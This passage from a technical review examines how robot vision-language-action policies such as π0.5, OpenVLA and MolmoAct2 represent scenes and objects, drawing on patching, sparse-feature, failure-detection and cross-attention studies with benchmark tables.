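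Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it was during the recording. In all 50 attempts, the patched robot went to the old position, often closing its gripper on air. They conclude that π0.5 stores movements tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace, and that the scene only determines which one the robot makes.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Layers 16 and 17 are the last two of the action expert's 18 layers (numbered from 0), so overwriting every action token there leaves the new scene almost no way to influence the output. Grant and colleagues found that if they also reuse the random noise from which π0.5 starts each set of actions, as they did on the physical arm, the patched policy outputs exactly the recorded action. The patched robot was therefore close to replaying a recording, and would have gone to the old position whether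 or not the policy normally tracks objects. Without patching, the same robot did reach for the object in its new place.

Rollouts without patching give better evidence that the policy stores object positions. When a benchmark moved the objects in LIBERO's scenes, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. This drop shows that the policy depends heavily on familiar layouts, but it doesn't identify the features responsible.

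The result also varies between policies. In OpenVLA-OFT, the movements followed the recorded task at 96.4% of steps when Grant and colleagues excluded near-ties, and 77.9% when they included them. In SmolVLA, the figure was 52.1%. It was 78.6% when they patched only SmolVLA's action expert and 25.6% when they patched only its vision-language part, so the action expert had more control over the arm's path.

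### Features that warn of a failure

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use a dictionary of features to explain why a policy failed. They fit the dictionary on every token of a layer near the middle of the policy, so its features also come from after the image encoder. They study OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA.

Feature names come from a fixed list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". A feature gets a concept's name only if the concept is nearly always true when the feature fires (high precision) and the feature fires on a large enough share of the moments when the concept is true (recall). The name must then hold on rollouts that weren't used to choose it.

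Named features can help distinguish failures that look the same to an observer. For example, a gripper might close before it reaches a bowl. If "gripper closing next" is active but "gripper near the bowl" is not, the method's diagnosis is that the policy triggered the close too early. If both are active, a wrong estimate of the bowl's position is a more likely cause.

During a rollout, a linear classifier tracks how often each named feature is active and how often it switches on and off, and raises an alarm when the pattern resembles past failures. On π0.5, it reached an AUROC of 0.991 and raised half as many false alarms as a detector that used the full activations, which reached 0.988. The named features therefore contain enough information to recognise a failure, but because the classifier is only a probe, this result doesn't show that the policy uses them.

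Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether the policy acts through these features by fixing one at a time at a high strength throughout a rollout. In OpenVLA, they did this with 14 features named after movements, such as "arm going down next". For 12 of them, the share of steps on which the arm moved in the named direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Random features at equal strength did not steer the arm. This is strong evidence that the named features can control the arm's movement in the named directions. It doesn't show that OpenVLA needs these features at their normal strengths. Showing that would require removal experiments like those of Jin and colleagues.

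These results conflict with an earlier study by Swann and colleagues, who divided features into general ones and memorised ones that fire only in a few episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues report that the earlier study classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 for OpenVLA. They attribute this to its method, which averaged all of a frame's tokens into one vector before training the dictionary. The objection is reasonable, because averaging would blur a feature that is active on only a few tokens. However, the studies also use different criteria, and a feature can pass the naming test on new rollouts of familiar tasks without being general in a broader sense.

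Knowing that a feature is memorised is not enough to tell whether the policy uses it. For example, a feature that fires only in one kitchen could control every movement the robot makes there.

### How many features redirect a reach

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* tests sufficiency in MolmoAct2 using dictionaries trained on about 52 million separate image, text and robot-state tokens. Two objects stand at opposite ends of a table, and the instruction names one. An automated search looks for the smallest set of feature edits that makes the policy reach for the other object. The study then applies the same edits to 52 new combinations of scene and instruction.

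| Where the edit is made | Features edited (average) | Share of the patching effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The object's name in the instruction, layer 3 | 3.5 | 81.9% |
| 63 image tokens, layer 7 | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| The token that produces the action, layer 23 | 1.0 | 98.2% |

The patching effect is the change produced by copying in the full activations instead of editing features. Reproducing this effect for the same choice between two objects takes from 1 to 36 features, depending on where the edit is made. One feature is enough near the output because the policy has already selected a target by then. The choice involves many features at the image tokens, which are the closest of the three edit locations to the vision encoder.

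These numbers are for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The study's preferred dictionary, which groups directions into blocks of three, needed only 20.4 blocks in the image tokens, but those blocks contain about 61 directions, more than the autoencoder's 36. The test also covers only the first movements the policy predicts, before errors can accumulate.

### Policies that learn which patches to read

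A designer can build a policy that selects its visual information, rather than look for unused features after training. If a policy instead averages all patches of a camera image into one vector, a cup that covers four of 256 patches contributes 4/256, or 1.6%, of that vector. A bottle that covers 20 patches contributes five times as much, even if it is irrelevant to the task.

Cross-attention takes a weighted average of the patches instead. The policy learns a query vector, compares it with every patch, and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. If the cup's patches score 6 and all the others score 0, the cup receives about 86% of the weight. Training adjusts the query in whatever way helps the policy predict the demonstrated movements.

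In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) use 48 such queries for each camera. Their policy has 48.9 million parameters, and its only image encoder is a Small DINOv2, which they fine-tune with the rest of the policy. The instruction adjusts the queries, so the policy can read different patches for different goals. The policy succeeded in 97.0% of LIBERO rollouts, about the same as π0.5, which has 3.3 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues then changed one part at a time, retraining the policy after each change.

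| Version of the policy | Successful LIBERO rollouts |
|---|---|
| DINOv2, trained further, 48 tokens per camera | 97.0% |
| All 256 patch tokens per camera | 83.2% |
| Same encoder, starting from random weights | 78.1% |
| DINOv2 with frozen weights | 77.2% |
| ResNet-34 pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs | 74.5% |

The policy performed worse when given every patch than when given a selection, so it benefits from compression. But each of the 48 tokens is a mixture of patches and may contain many features, so the experiment doesn't show which of DINOv2's features are unnecessary.

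The frozen DINOv2 encoder did no better than an encoder that started from random weights and learned only from robot demonstrations. DINOv2's pretraining was useful as a starting point, but its original features were not enough for this policy. A feature that matters in the finished policy may therefore not match any feature in a dictionary of the original DINOv2. Each result appears to come from a single training run, and a larger action network might make better use of frozen features.

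Chen and colleagues also use an action probe to study the selected tokens without running the robot. They freeze the part of the policy that produces the tokens, then train a small network to predict the demonstrated movements from the visual tokens alone. Like any probe, this measures what information the tokens contain but doesn't show how the policy uses it.

They compared the fixed number of tokens with a variational information bottleneck, which limits information in a different way. In its usual form, it replaces each token with a random sample from a learned distribution and minimises

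action error + β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z|x) is the distribution of the token z for image x, p(z) is a fixed distribution that does not depend on the image, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The penalty increases with the amount of information the token contains about the image, and β sets the penalty's weight. In principle, the penalty should remove information the task does not need.

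The bottleneck lowered success on LIBERO's goal tasks from 95.8% to 33.0%. Chen and colleagues explain that it suppressed the selection of tokens according to the instruction. Each scene in these tasks allows several goals, and without any instruction the policy's success rate was only 9.2%. So a general penalty on information can remove essential information along with the surplus. The loss may depend on the strength of the penalty, so this result doesn't rule out every information bottleneck.

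*Body Schema Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each joint of a robot its own query over DINOv2's patches. A separate query for the whole body guides commands such as walking speed. The policy starts from a rough guess at the next movements and refines it repeatedly. Because the queries depend on the current guess, a joint can draw on different patches as its planned movement changes.

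They tested it on nine tasks with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The comparison includes Diffusion Policy, which summarises the image in one pooled vector for the whole body, and Patch Policy. Patch Policy uses the same DINOv2 encoder as the body-query policy and has about as many parameters, but it generates actions differently. Each number in the table is out of 90 attempts.

| Policy | Distracting objects | New materials and lighting | New object and robot positions |
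|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, pooled vector | 43 | 42 | 26 |
| Patch Policy | 65 | 66 | 46 |
| Body-part queries | 74 | 76 | 71 |

Both policies that read separate patches did much better than Diffusion Policy, which pools them. Diffusion Policy also differs in other ways, so pooling may not explain the whole gap. Patch Policy is a closer comparison for testing body-part queries. With distracting objects, the policy using these queries had only nine more successes than Patch Policy, which could partly be chance with 90 attempts each. When positions changed, it had 25 more. Body-part queries may therefore help less with ignoring irrelevant objects than with linking what the camera shows to the position of each joint.

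Zhang and colleagues also found that commands for the arms and hands depended strongly on the objects in the task, while commands for moving the base depended on more of the scene. The policy learned this division from demonstrations, without being given labels for which parts of the scene were relevant. During the same movement, a patch of floor could matter for moving the base but not the hand.
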